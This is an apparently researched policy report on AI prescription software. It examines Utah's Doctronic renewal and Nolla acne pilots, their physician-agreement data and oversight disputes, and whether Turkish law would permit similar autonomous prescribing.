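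Another objection, a democratic one, is that no legislature has voted to let software prescribe for acne, even though patients bear the risk of its mistakes. Utah's lawmakers voted for a general procedure, and two officials used it to make an exception to one of the state's main protections for patients. Nolla's patients give informed consent, but they are no better able to judge an app than to judge a doctor.

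The Legislature had a chance to object, though, when it amended the Act during its 2026 session, after Doctronic's pilot had become public. It could have excluded prescribing or required a vote on each medical use, but instead it added the second extension and requirements for audits and consumer disclosures. This suggests that lawmakers were comfortable with the programme in general. It doesn't show that they debated whether software should diagnose patients, which no prescription pilot was doing at the time.

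The Office could prompt that debate, since it must report its findings and any recommended legislation to a legislative committee before 30 November each year. But the 2026 deadline fell only eight weeks after the acne pilot began, too soon to provide much evidence about first prescriptions.

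## What has Utah's earlier pilot for repeat prescriptions shown?

Nine months before the acne pilot began, Utah announced that the company Doctronic would use software to renew prescriptions that doctors had already written. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called this the first state-approved US programme to let AI take part in decisions about renewals. Over the first five months, physicians endorsed most of the renewals that the software recommended.

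However, those physicians worked for Doctronic, and they approved each renewal before a pharmacy received it. They were still doing so in July, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The published results therefore describe software under close supervision and don't show how safely it would renew prescriptions alone.

### How a renewal works

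Suppose Dale, a patient in Utah, takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. Under the proposal that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted, he opens a free account on Doctronic's website, proves his identity through an outside service, and photographs his pill bottle. The software checks that the name on the label is his, reads the drug and dose, and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds one with a different dose, it passes him to a physician.

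Next, the software asks why Dale takes the drug, whether it is working and whether he has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, new illnesses, recent lab tests and anything else he takes. If it determines that a renewal is appropriate, it authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, and the pharmacy sees that the prescription came from an AI. A physician takes over if the case looks complicated, and Dale or his pharmacist can ask for one at any point. The software can't change his dose or start a new drug, and after a limited number of renewals he has to see a clinician.

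The original list had 192 drugs, including treatments for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and vitamins. It left out injections and controlled substances (drugs the law restricts because people may abuse them). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, also describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine lab monitoring. This is only loosely true, because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally adjust using blood tests, and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug for which the same memorandum recommends a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal.

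### The three phases

The signed agreement sets three phases. In the first, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians afterwards review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. In the third, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Some press accounts, including Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, leave out the 1,000 patients and describe a 10% sample directly after the first phase.

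The Office later tightened the rule for leaving phase one. According to its FAQ, each group of medications now advances separately, once physicians have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group. Before the change, 250 prescriptions of any kind were enough, so blood thinners could have advanced on reviews of simple blood pressure renewals, even if physicians had reviewed hardly any blood thinner prescriptions. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians must review 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can leave phase one.

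The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no figure that the company must reach. Nolla, by contrast, needs 95% agreement. The Office still has to approve Doctronic's move to phase two, so it can refuse if the results look poor. But without a number fixed in advance, outsiders can't easily tell whether the Office has held the company to a consistent standard.

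### The first five months

The Office published its first detailed results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains what each percentage is a share of. Because the bases differ, the last column below converts the percentages into cases per 100 requests.

| Result | Percentage | Base | Cases per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 72% | All requests | 72 |
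| First physician agreed | 91% | Recommended renewals | 66 |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% | Recommended renewals | 70 |
| Software passed the case to a physician | 28% | All requests | 28 |
| Physician agreed that this was right | 69% | Cases passed on | 19 |
| Physician found it overcautious | 31% | Cases passed on | 9 |

When the first physician didn't endorse a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second physician then reviewed the case and agreed with the software about two-thirds of the time. In roughly two of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewal and neither physician endorsed it.

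The 97% figure is somewhat flattering because second physicians reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so their reviews could raise the software's score but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the approved renewals, they would probably have objected to some of them.

Still, the software seems to have sorted easy cases from hard ones, though not perfectly. If the overcautious cases count as ones that it could safely have renewed, a program that renewed every prescription would have matched the first physician about 74% of the time. Doctronic's software matched the physician in 91% of the cases it chose to renew.

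Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare reports the number of cases, but Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If the software had recommended 200 renewals, for example, its long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 94%.

Small error rates also produce many errors when a service grows. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Doctronic's founders expected that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At the pilot's rates, 10,000 requests would lead to 7,200 recommended renewals. The first physician would want more information on about 650 of these renewals, and neither physician would endorse about 216. Because phase three checks only a sample, most of those would go out unchecked.

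Many of the disputed renewals would probably do no harm. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic had rated the risk in each reported disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at most. The Office had also received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is reassuring about the pilot as a whole but is weak evidence about the software itself, since a physician had the chance to stop each bad renewal. Outside testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the Office concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

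The benefits are even less clear. Utah mainly hopes that easier renewals will stop people from running out of medicine. The Office's memorandum cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. But people miss doses for many reasons, including cost, side effects and forgetting, and quicker renewals don't address most of them. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription.

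After three months, the Office had only anecdotes about benefits, such as support in several languages and service at any hour. It had put off most measurements until later phases. To find out whether the pilot helps, the state would need to compare how often users and similar non-users run out of their drugs. Counting satisfied customers wouldn't be enough, because people who choose an online service may already be better than average at managing their medicines.

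### Who checked the software's decisions

Doctronic needs good results to leave phase one, and it employs the physicians who produce them. Those physicians have some reason to be careful, because their names go on the prescriptions and patients can sue. But a physician who often objects makes more work for their employer, so even an honest physician could easily become a little more lenient without noticing.

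The overcaution figure may be the more worrying one. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications in response to such cases. If the company's physicians were too quick to call a case overcautious, this tuning would make the software less careful. The Office wrote in its data sheet that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it wasn't rushing to reduce overcaution.

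Like Nolla's reviewers, these physicians saw only the information the software had gathered. In a stronger test, independent physicians would phone a sample of patients, read their full medical records and decide on each renewal without seeing the software's answer.

In *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide presentation for the state's Medical Licensing Board, the Office reported starting an independent evaluation and third-party validation of Doctronic's data. Validation might only confirm that the company added up its figures correctly, so it matters whether the evaluators also assess the cases independently. The FAQ is recent enough to cover the October acne pilot, but it gives no results from the evaluation.

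According to the same presentation, physicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other, but the slides don't give the rate of agreement between physicians. If the claim is correct, 91% may be close to the best possible score, because no software can agree with two physicians who disagree. Doctronic's better-known figure, a 99.2% match with doctors, comes from 500 urgent-care visits, not renewals.

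Doctronic's agreement ran for twelve months from October 2025. According to the FAQ, the Office decides whether to continue the pilot, and it is unclear whether the Office has extended it.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the Office recommending that it suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion. They objected that they had learned of the pilot only after it started, and they disputed that renewals are routine. They argued that a doctor renewing a prescription should check the dose, side effects and other drugs, and that a patient who keeps renewing without those checks may spend years on a treatment that no longer suits them.

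The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It invited the board to look at the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. In a footnote, it also criticised the members for writing the letter outside a public meeting.

The reply defends phase one well but is less convincing about the later phases, which were the reason for the pilot and the board's main concern. The complaint about consultation was also fair, because the parties signed the agreement in October 2025, more than two months before the announcement, and had plenty of time to show it to the board. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, was speaking only for himself when he summed up the state's message to ABC News as "And no, you don't have a say in it".

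The Office answered the medical argument in its May memorandum. Its best point is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board described. Clinicians commonly work through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient, and online services renew drugs for people whose records they have never seen. In an emergency, a Utah pharmacist can supply 30 days of many medicines without asking the prescriber. Doctronic's software looks weak compared with a doctor who reads the whole record, but many patients don't have a doctor who does this.

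But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also conceded that these comparisons have limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. A full record also helps most with long-term illness, because a drug that was right last year may be wrong now if the patient's kidneys have weakened. A pharmacy record shows that Dale collected his pills, but not how well his kidneys are working. David Nau, a pharmacy professor, says in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, while the software can't. He adds that the patient's usual doctor might not find out about the renewal.

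The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or hold a free video visit. It decided against this, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider and such a requirement would make the service harder for them to use. Instead, it proposed that Doctronic recommend these steps and record why patients decline them. This is a reasonable compromise for low-risk drugs, and the recorded reasons could be useful. It protects patients on riskier drugs less, and the Office proposed stricter rules for them. People on certain blood thinners, for example, would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician after about 90 days.

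The Office has since removed two drugs from the list. Flecainide, a heart drug, can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms in some patients, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, can cause dependence. The reviewers who checked the list before launch had left both on it. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about heart-rhythm drugs, which is good evidence that consulting them earlier would have made the pilot safer.

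The presentation to the board included a request for help with about 40 new proposals. That is a lot for the joint working group formed after the dispute to examine closely, so the arrangement could easily become a formality.

### Objections from outside Utah

The American Medical Association (AMA) objects to the principle of the pilot more than to its results. John Whyte, its chief executive, told Nolan in January that "physicians must remain responsible for clinical decisions" and that even routine care requires someone who can recognise when a case isn't routine. No agreement rate would fully resolve his objection, which is partly about who is accountable. But the AMA compares the software with an attentive physician, and for a patient who can't get an appointment before the pills run out, the alternative may be no medicine.

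The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, made a more testable demand in June. It asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is evidence from independent, peer-reviewed studies that look for missed problems, medication errors and worse results for disadvantaged groups. It wrote that agreement rates alone don't establish that the software is safe to work by itself. Doctronic could meet the College's condition, though probably not within a one-year pilot.

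Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford University, took a middle position in her March commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards, such as the early physician reviews and the limits on using patients' data. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Mello argues that the idea deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand" because of the shortage of providers.

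Mello also listed several gaps, and the state has since acted on some of them. The pilot had no plan for an independent evaluation, but one is now under way. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed responsibility for harm, and in May the Office proposed deleting a clause saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". For harm from renewals, it also wanted to lift a cap on damages that could have been as low as $200. Mello told Marketplace in June (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts still hadn't worked out who is responsible for an AI's mistakes.

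Two of Mello's concerns are harder to fix. Doctors often use an expiring prescription to bring a patient in, and may then find something unrelated, such as a new heart murmur. Software that makes renewals easier removes some of those visits, and the agreement rate can't measure what doctors would have found. Mello also warns of "scope creep", where a company expands or changes a tool after approval with less scrutiny than it faced initially. Doctronic's founders have told reporters they hope to add injectable drugs and, eventually, new prescriptions such as antibiotics.

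### From renewals to first prescriptions

When Dale asks for a renewal, someone has already diagnosed his high blood pressure, ruled out other causes and chosen lisinopril, and he has taken it without serious trouble. The software mainly has to notice whether anything has changed, and it can check his answers against a label and a pharmacy record. Nolla's software has to decide what is wrong with Elif's skin and which treatments are unsafe for her, using only her photographs and answers. Doctronic's results come from a different company's product and contain almost no information about how well software does that.

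In another respect, Doctronic has the harder job. A mistake with a blood thinner can kill someone, while a poorly chosen acne cream usually causes irritation. Doctronic's physicians also sometimes wanted more information, such as lab results, before agreeing to a renewal, and acne creams rarely require lab tests. Although diagnosing a new patient is the more demanding task, Nolla could therefore reach 95% agreement more easily than Doctronic, so a higher score for Nolla wouldn't show that its software was better.

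The state's experience of supervising Doctronic is more applicable to Nolla's pilot than Doctronic's medical results are. Nolla's pilot began with several protections that Doctronic's lacked, including a numerical target, advice from members of the medical board, review of each early case by two physicians, and a ban on disclaiming liability for medical harm. The FAQ describes the two physicians as "independent", but this may mean only that they review cases separately. If Nolla pays both, its agreement rate will have the same weakness as Doctronic's.

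## Who may examine patients and prescribe under Turkish law?

In Turkey, only doctors may diagnose illnesses and prescribe for them, though dentists may do both for the teeth, gums and jaw. An app that prescribed before a doctor had seen the case, as Nolla's app may do from the second stage of the Utah pilot, would break a 1928 law, and only parliament could change the law. Doctors may use software for advice. A Turkish clinic could probably run something close to the pilot's first stage today, because in that stage a doctor reviews the case before the prescription is issued.

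### The law on practising medicine

Article 1 of the *Tababet ve Şuabatı San'atlarının Tarzı İcrasına Dair Kanun* (1928), usually called Law No. 1219, requires a medical degree of anyone who practises medicine or treats patients in any way. Under Article 25, a person without a degree who treats patients or poses as a doctor faces two to five years in prison and a fine, even if they charged nothing, the patient agreed and no one was harmed.

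Additional Article 13, which covers the other health professions, bars everyone except doctors and dentists from diagnosing patients directly, planning their treatment or writing prescriptions. It also describes each profession's job. A mammography technician, for example, may sort breast scans into positive and negative for cancer, but only to prepare them for a radiologist, who makes the decision. Decision-support software does much the same work, so it fits easily into this system.

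Neither article mentions software. A company could argue that its app isn't a "health professional", so Additional Article 13 doesn't cover it. But Article 1 would still be a problem, because it requires whoever treats the patient to have a degree, and an app can't have one. It is less clear whom a court would punish. Turkish criminal law doesn't impose criminal penalties on companies themselves, so a prosecutor would probably charge the managers who launched the service. They might reply that they had never treated anyone, but that is a weak defence because they built the app to treat patients.

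A Utah licence wouldn't entitle Nolla's own physicians to treat Elif remotely in Istanbul, because Law No. 1219 requires foreign-trained doctors to have their diplomas checked and registered before they practise in Turkey.

The Health Ministry's online copy of the law includes amendments up to 2014, but parliament changed the law again in July 2025. *Türkiye’s Healthcare System Undergoes Major Legal Reforms*, a summary by the law firm Gün + Partners, says the 2025 changes limited doctors to two workplaces and allowed electronic consent. It mentions no change to who may diagnose or prescribe. The ministry's regulation on family medicine, the *Aile Hekimliği Uygulama Yönetmeliği*, last amended in April 2026, still gives both tasks to the doctor. The nurses and midwives who work with family doctors may give medicines only on the doctor's instructions.

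### Who signs an electronic prescription

Turkish doctors already sign prescriptions electronically, as Yaman (2026), an opposition member of parliament, noted in a written question to the health minister in February. Law No. 5070, on electronic signatures, gives a secure electronic signature the same force as a handwritten one. It defines the signatory as a natural person and requires the signing device to be under that person's sole control. Software can therefore fill in a prescription, but it can't have its own signature. If a doctor left a signing card plugged in overnight for a program to use, the resulting signatures would arguably be invalid.

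A doctor could lawfully sign prescriptions that software had drafted, but might sign them without reading them. Yaman's question was about a similar problem in billing. The ministry wanted doctors at some hospitals to approve their past procedures electronically at the end of each billing period. Yaman objected that nobody could easily review so many procedures one by one, and that bulk approval could in effect shift responsibility onto the doctors. The same objection would apply to a clinic that gave one doctor 300 acne prescriptions to sign in one morning.

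### Treating patients remotely

Until 2022, even doctors had no clear right to treat patients remotely. Gün + Partners' *Uzaktan Sağlık Hizmetlerinin Sunumu*, which discusses the ministry's draft rules, explains that medical ethics rules barred doctors from examining, diagnosing or treating patients at a distance. Some private hospitals began offering remote care anyway during the COVID-19 pandemic.

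The final regulation took effect on 10 February 2022. It covers permits for health facilities, software registration, and inspections (Erdem & Erdem, *The Regulation on the Provision of Remote Health Services Has Been Published*, 2022). It also sets out which remote services are allowed and who may provide them (Kulular, *Legal Assessment on Online Platforms in the Context of Remote Healthcare Services*).

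The regulation treats software as a means of communication. The ministry's *Uzaktan Sağlık Bilgi Sistemi Kılavuzu*, a guide to remote health information systems, quotes the regulation's definition of such a system as secure software for written, audio or video communication that the ministry has either produced or registered. Outside developers can build one if the ministry authorises them and the system meets its minimum standards. The definition fits a video call with a doctor or a secure exchange of messages and photographs, but it doesn't obviously fit an app that assesses the patient by itself, because the patient isn't communicating with anyone.

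To offer acne care in Turkey, a company like Nolla would have to get a health facility permit or work with a clinic that has one. It would also need a registered system and doctors licensed in Turkey. Recruiting part-time doctors could be difficult now that each doctor may work at no more than two institutions.

Elif might not need such a company, because in April 2026 the ministry added remote care to family doctors' duties, under procedures it sets. Her own family doctor could look at her photographs, ask whether she plans to become pregnant and prescribe a cream.

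### Software as a medical device

Turkey's Medical Device Regulation of 2021 closely follows the EU's Regulation 2017/745, because Turkey is in a customs union with the EU. Under both, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Its class depends on how much harm a wrong answer could cause:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa.
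- It moves up to Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery.
- It is in Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

An app that suggests creams for mild acne would probably be in Class IIa. If it could also choose isotretinoin capsules, a regulator might well put it in a higher class because of the risk of birth defects. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess software in Class IIa or above before the manufacturer can apply the CE mark, which shows that a product meets the rules. Permission from the American FDA wouldn't replace this assessment.

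The classification rule is written for software that gives someone information to use in making a decision. Autonomous software makes the decision itself, so it doesn't quite fit the wording. Regulators would presumably put it in at least as high a class, since no doctor checks its decisions for mistakes before they affect the patient.

The CE mark only allows the manufacturer to sell the software. Scalpels have CE marks too, and Law No. 1219 still determines who may operate with them. Complying with device rules therefore does not exempt anyone from the ban on unlicensed treatment, though breaking them adds to the penalties. Since July 2025, anyone who distributes or uses fake medical devices can be fined between 1 million and 10 million lira, according to Gün + Partners.

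The EU's AI Act adds duties, including human oversight, for medical software that a notified body must assess. It doesn't apply to a service used only by patients in Turkey, but a Turkish company would have to comply with it to sell the same software in the EU.

### Photographs and health records

Under Turkey's data protection law, Law No. 6698, a photograph of Elif's face is personal data. If an app uses it to assess her skin, the result is health data, and if the app uses it to recognise her, it is processing biometric data. Both get stricter protection, so the company needs one of a short list of legal grounds. One is the patient's explicit consent. Another covers people bound by professional secrecy, and authorised institutions, when they need the data for diagnosis or treatment. A clinic could rely on the second ground, but a software company without doctors probably couldn't, so it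 would need Elif's consent, which she could later withdraw.

Sending her photographs to servers in the United States would require a further safeguard. A company would typically sign a standard contract with the recipient and notify Turkey's data protection authority within five working days.

The law also lets people object to an unfavourable result that comes solely from automated analysis. Elif could use this right if the app refused to treat her. But she could object only afterwards, and the right doesn't stop a company from automating the decision.

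A separate ministry regulation controls access to the records in e-Nabız. The *Kişisel Sağlık Verileri Hakkında Yönetmelik Değişiklikleri Karşılaştırma Tablosu* (2025), a table comparing the old and new rules, sets out the changes of 3 December 2025. A patient's family doctor can open the records at any time. Other doctors can open them only while they or their hospital are treating the patient, and only as far as the treatment requires. Patients can lock their records, and a doctor then normally needs a code sent to the patient's phone to open them.

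These rules give doctors access and don't mention software. An app working without a doctor would therefore have only the information Elif gave it. If she forgot to mention a medicine she already takes, the app couldn't look it up.

The ministry amended the same regulation on 4 July 2026, but on a different subject. Hergüner Bilgen Üçer's *New Regulation On Personal Health Data* (2026) explains that people can now ask for an old diagnosis to be reassessed. A board of doctors decides, and employers must generally rely on its report instead of the old diagnosis. The law firm's summary doesn't mention face images or AI, but the amendment could still matter to patients of an AI service. If software wrongly recorded a lasting skin disease in Elif's file, she might need a board of at least three doctors to correct it.

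### Elif's prescription, step by step

Suppose a Turkish company copied the Utah acne app and Elif signed up in Istanbul. The table shows what the app's software could do without a doctor.

| Step | Main Turkish rules | Could software do it alone? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assessment | Law No. 1219; remote health regulation of 2022 | It could collect her answers, but a doctor must assess them | An act of parliament, then new remote care rules |
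| Image analysis | Medical device and data protection rules | Yes, if it only prepares the images for a doctor | Nothing, if the software has a CE mark and a legal ground for using the photographs |
| Diagnosis | Law No. 1219 | No | An act of parliament |
| Prescription | Law No. 1219; electronic signature law | It could write a draft, but a doctor must decide and sign | An act of parliament, including a rule on whose name goes on the prescription |
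| Pharmacy | Pharmacy law; drug-tracking rules | It could send the prescription, but a pharmacy must supply the drug | Pharmacies would need a rule telling them to accept prescriptions from AI |

Gün + Partners report that each medicine pack has a code that the pharmacy must record in a national tracking system. The system can show that Elif's cream is genuine, but not that it suits her.

Most of this process is lawful if a doctor makes the diagnosis and prescribes the treatment. The software could ask the questions, analyse the photographs and draft a prescription for a retinoid cream. A doctor at a permitted clinic would then read everything, including Elif's comment about becoming pregnant, choose a different treatment and sign the prescription. This resembles stage one in Utah, but whether a form and photographs are enough for an examination would depend on the case. A doctor who couldn't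 tell acne from rosacea in the pictures would have to call Elif or ask her to come in.

The later stages would be illegal even if a doctor's name appeared on every prescription, because the software treating patients would have no medical degree.

### Why a ministry regulation wouldn't be enough

The Health Ministry often changes the rules on who does what, but those changes don't show that it could give AI this authority by itself. August's leflunomide change, for example, only widened the list of drugs that family doctors, who were already licensed to practise medicine, could prescribe under the insurance rules. The 2022 remote care regulation also left the work with licensed professionals.

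AI prescribing would contradict Law No. 1219 itself. Under the Turkish constitution, a ministry regulation can't override a statute, and a presidential decree can't cover a matter that a statute expressly regulates. In 2011, the government rewrote Article 1 by a decree with the force of law, but constitutional changes that took effect in 2018 ended its power to issue such decrees outside states of emergency.

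Parliament would probably authorise AI by adding an exception to Article 3, as it has done several times for people who aren't doctors. In 1993 it let army medics carry out minor procedures during their service. In 2005 it let paramedics treat emergencies, and in 2014 it let trained soldiers and special police give emergency care when no health worker was available. In most of these cases, parliament left the details to a regulation. For AI, it could list the permitted conditions and drugs, say who is responsible for mistakes, and leave the technical standards to the ministry.

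The ministry might issue a regulation that describes the software as a tool and lets a doctor approve a general protocol once, after which the software would prescribe under that doctor's name. Utah relies on something similar. In Turkey, this would conflict with Additional Article 13, which doesn't let even an experienced nurse diagnose a patient and write a prescription, so it would be odd if a doctor could delegate that work to an app. A medical association could ask the Council of State, Turkey's highest administrative court, to annul the regulation, and it would have a strong case.

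### Could Turkey run a trial like Utah's?

No Turkish equivalent of Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements had been found for health software by 6 December 2026, although a small scheme could easily have been missed. Any such scheme could suspend the ban on unlicensed treatment only if it had a basis in statute.

The provisions on doctors in Law No. 1219 contain only one power that looks at all similar. In exceptional circumstances, the ministry may let people it has trained perform circumcisions under a doctor's supervision, and Parliament had to add a sentence to the law in 2014 to allow this.

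Researchers could still test the software lawfully in a clinical study, with approval from an ethics committee and, where necessary, the medicines and medical devices agency. Unlike in Utah's pilot, the software and a doctor could assess each patient separately, and the doctor would write the prescription. Such a study couldn't show what happens when patients use the software without a doctor, but it would be a sensible step before asking parliament to change the law.

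### Who would be liable for a wrong prescription?

If the software picked the retinoid cream, nobody noticed Elif's comment and she was harmed, Turkey's general compensation rules would apply. The result would depend on where she was treated and whether a doctor had signed.

At a private practice, a doctor who signed the prescription would owe Elif the care expected of a competent doctor, regardless of who or what drafted it. The doctor couldn't escape liability by blaming the software, because the doctor could have read the comment about pregnancy. The doctor would be in a stronger position if the app had lost the comment before the doctor saw the file. Elif would then have a better claim against the company, unless a careful doctor would have asked about pregnancy anyway.

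A private hospital is generally liable for its staff's mistakes. Under Article 66 of the Code of Obligations, a business with employees must also pay for harm caused by its activities unless it can prove that its working arrangements were suitable for preventing the harm. This rule could help patients a great deal because they wouldn't have to work out why the software had failed. The hospital would have to show that it had organised the work properly, which would be hard if it had given one doctor 300 prescriptions to approve in a morning.

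If Elif went to a state hospital, she would normally sue the administration instead of the doctor. The administration could later try to recover any damages it paid from a doctor who was at fault. She might also argue that the ministry had been careless in registering a faulty system, but this would be harder to prove. Utah's law protects the state from paying for losses in its pilots. Turkey would find it difficult to copy that protection, because its constitution makes the administration liable for damage caused by its own actions.

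**The manufacturer.** Law No. 7223, on product safety, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by products that don't meet safety rules. It defines a product as any substance, preparation or goods, so it is unclear whether software that a patient downloads counts. Elif's lawyer would argue the law should cover an app that does the job of a physical device. The company would reply that an app is a service, so Elif must prove the company was at fault. The EU has settled this question for its members with a directive that expressly includes software and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Turkey isn't bound by the directive but may well follow it, because it aligns many of its product rules with the EU's.

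Patients and companies could also dispute whether Article 71 of the Code of Obligations applies. Under that article, businesses that pose a significant danger must pay for typical harm even if they did nothing wrong. A patient could argue that software which treats thousands of people can repeat one mistake thousands of times. A company could answer that the article is meant for activities likely to cause frequent or serious harm despite every precaution, and that prescribing acne creams is not one of them. The company would probably win on acne creams, but it would have a much harder time if its software prescribed blood thinners.

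If the service ran without any doctor, Elif could prove fault more easily, because the company's breach of Law No. 1219 would be strong evidence of it. Nolla's agreement in Utah waives some licensing rules, but a Turkish company would have no such waiver. Elif would still have to show that the cream caused the harm, and collecting compensation might be the bigger problem. Turkish doctors must carry malpractice insurance, but it covers the doctor's own liability, and an illegal start-up may have neither insurance nor money.

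### What is before parliament

None of the 2025 and 2026 health bills found for this report proposes letting AI prescribe. The largest was bill 2/3174, which the health committee of the Turkish parliament (TBMM) accepted on 3 July 2025, according to the committee's minutes (TBMM, 2025). The bill became Law No. 7557 later that month. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye advances health care system with new legislative proposal* describes the bill's contents as a proposal, so anyone who finds the article now could mistake it for a new bill.

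In January 2026 the opposition member Mustafa Bilici submitted a bill titled *3359 Sayılı Sağlık Hizmetleri Temel Kanunu'nda Değişiklik Yapılmasına Dair Kanun Teklifi* (Bilici, 2026). Under the bill, if a properly informed patient refuses a test or treatment, courts would presume that the health professional isn't to blame for the consequences. Parliament sent it to the health committee on 12 January. The bill doesn't mention AI, but it could affect services that use it. If a doctor reviewing Elif's photographs told her to come in for an examination and she refused, the doctor could benefit from the presumption. A company whose app gave the same advice probably couldn't, because the presumption protects health professionals.

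Bill 2/3542, which reached the same committee on 24 February 2026, concerns clinical psychologists who work only online. Its explanatory text (TBMM, 2026) criticises the current rules on private practice for covering only work from physical premises. If licensed psychologists have trouble offering an online service under these rules, a company without licensed staff would find it far harder.

Parliament's work on AI has been more general. It set up its research commission partly to prepare a legal framework, and the commission heard from the Health Ministry and the founder of Hevi AI, a health AI company, on 25 February 2025 (TBMM, 2025). The commission's report was out by 1 April 2026, when TMMOB (2026), the union of engineers' and architects' chambers, criticised it for treating AI mainly in terms of growth, competitiveness and efficient administration, and for not fully assessing the risks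 to privacy and professional autonomy.

In September the commission's chair, Fatih Dönmez, described two of its proposals, a national AI safety strategy and a Turkish AI agency, according to Son Dakika's *'Yapay zeka durdurulsun' tartışmalarına TBMM Yapay Zeka Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez de dahil* (2026). He said the aim was to strengthen oversight, not to slow the technology. The commission's report also fed into the government's *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (2026), an action plan for 2026 to 2030. An action plan can give ministries tasks and deadlines but can't change who may practise medicine.

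The planned law on the medical profession, which was still a draft on 15 October according to Haberler, could do that. If the draft is published, the changes to check for are any to Articles 1 and 25 of Law No. 1219 and to the sentence in Additional Article 13 that reserves prescribing for doctors and dentists.

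## What does Turkey's health system use AI for?

Turkey's public health system uses AI to mark suspicious areas on scans, point patients to the right kind of doctor and look for irregularities in hospital records. Officials have not described any system that writes prescriptions. This fits the law, which lets software advise doctors but not replace them.

Two health officials presented their projects to parliament's AI commission on 25 February 2025. The minutes, TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025), give a detailed official account, but they are almost two years old, so some of the pilots may have grown or ended since.

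### The department and the institute

The Health Ministry set up a department for AI and innovative technologies in July 2024. Özgür Sezer, who runs the ministry's health information systems, told the commission that the department was working on 11 projects, some of them still pilots. The department was also drafting a strategy for AI in health and designing a "pre-approval" process for AI products that companies want to sell to public or private hospitals. The last step would be clinical validation, which compares the software's answers with those of specialists. Sezer said that software with a 60% or 70% success rate is of little use in medicine, giving the example of a patient who is told they are healthy based on the software's result and turns out to have cancer a month later.

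The second body is TÜYZE, the national institute for health data and AI. It dates from 2019 and belongs to TÜSEB, the state's group of health research institutes. TÜYZE funds outside researchers, builds some software itself and helps shape policy. Its president, Hakkı Muammer Karakaş, told the commission that TÜSEB's grants used to produce mostly theses and papers, and that TÜSEB now wants products that can be sold abroad.

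### What the software does, and who acts on it

The best-documented system reads mammograms from the state's breast cancer screening programme, which covers women aged 40 to 69. A presidential office built the first version in 2021 using 10,000 labelled images, and the ministry developed it further with 193,000 images from its own database. The software grades each scan on BI-RADS, a scale radiologists use to record how suspicious a mammogram looks. If a scan gets one of the two most suspicious grades, the system sends it to two radiologists on the day it arrives.

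Sezer put the software's accuracy at about 92%, but that figure alone doesn't show how many dangerous scans the software grades as normal. A program can have high accuracy and still miss every cancer, because cancer is rare among people who attend screening. Health Minister Kemal Memişoğlu told parliament in November 2026 that 8.2 million screenings for all types of cancer had found 21,179 cases in a year, according to Anka Haber's *TBMM Plan ve Bütçe Komisyonu... Sağlık Bakanı Memişoğlu* (2026). That is about one in 390, so a program that labelled everyone healthy would be right more than 99% of the time. The ministry's software grades scans, which is a different task, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

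By July 2026 a system called METRA had analysed more than 330,000 mammography examinations, according to a speech by Memişoğlu reported by Anadolu Ajansı. METRA flags suspicious areas for the doctor, and the minister said the doctor makes the final assessment. Karakaş had named METRA as one of his institute's projects. It is unclear whether METRA uses the software Sezer described, so the 92% figure may not apply to it.

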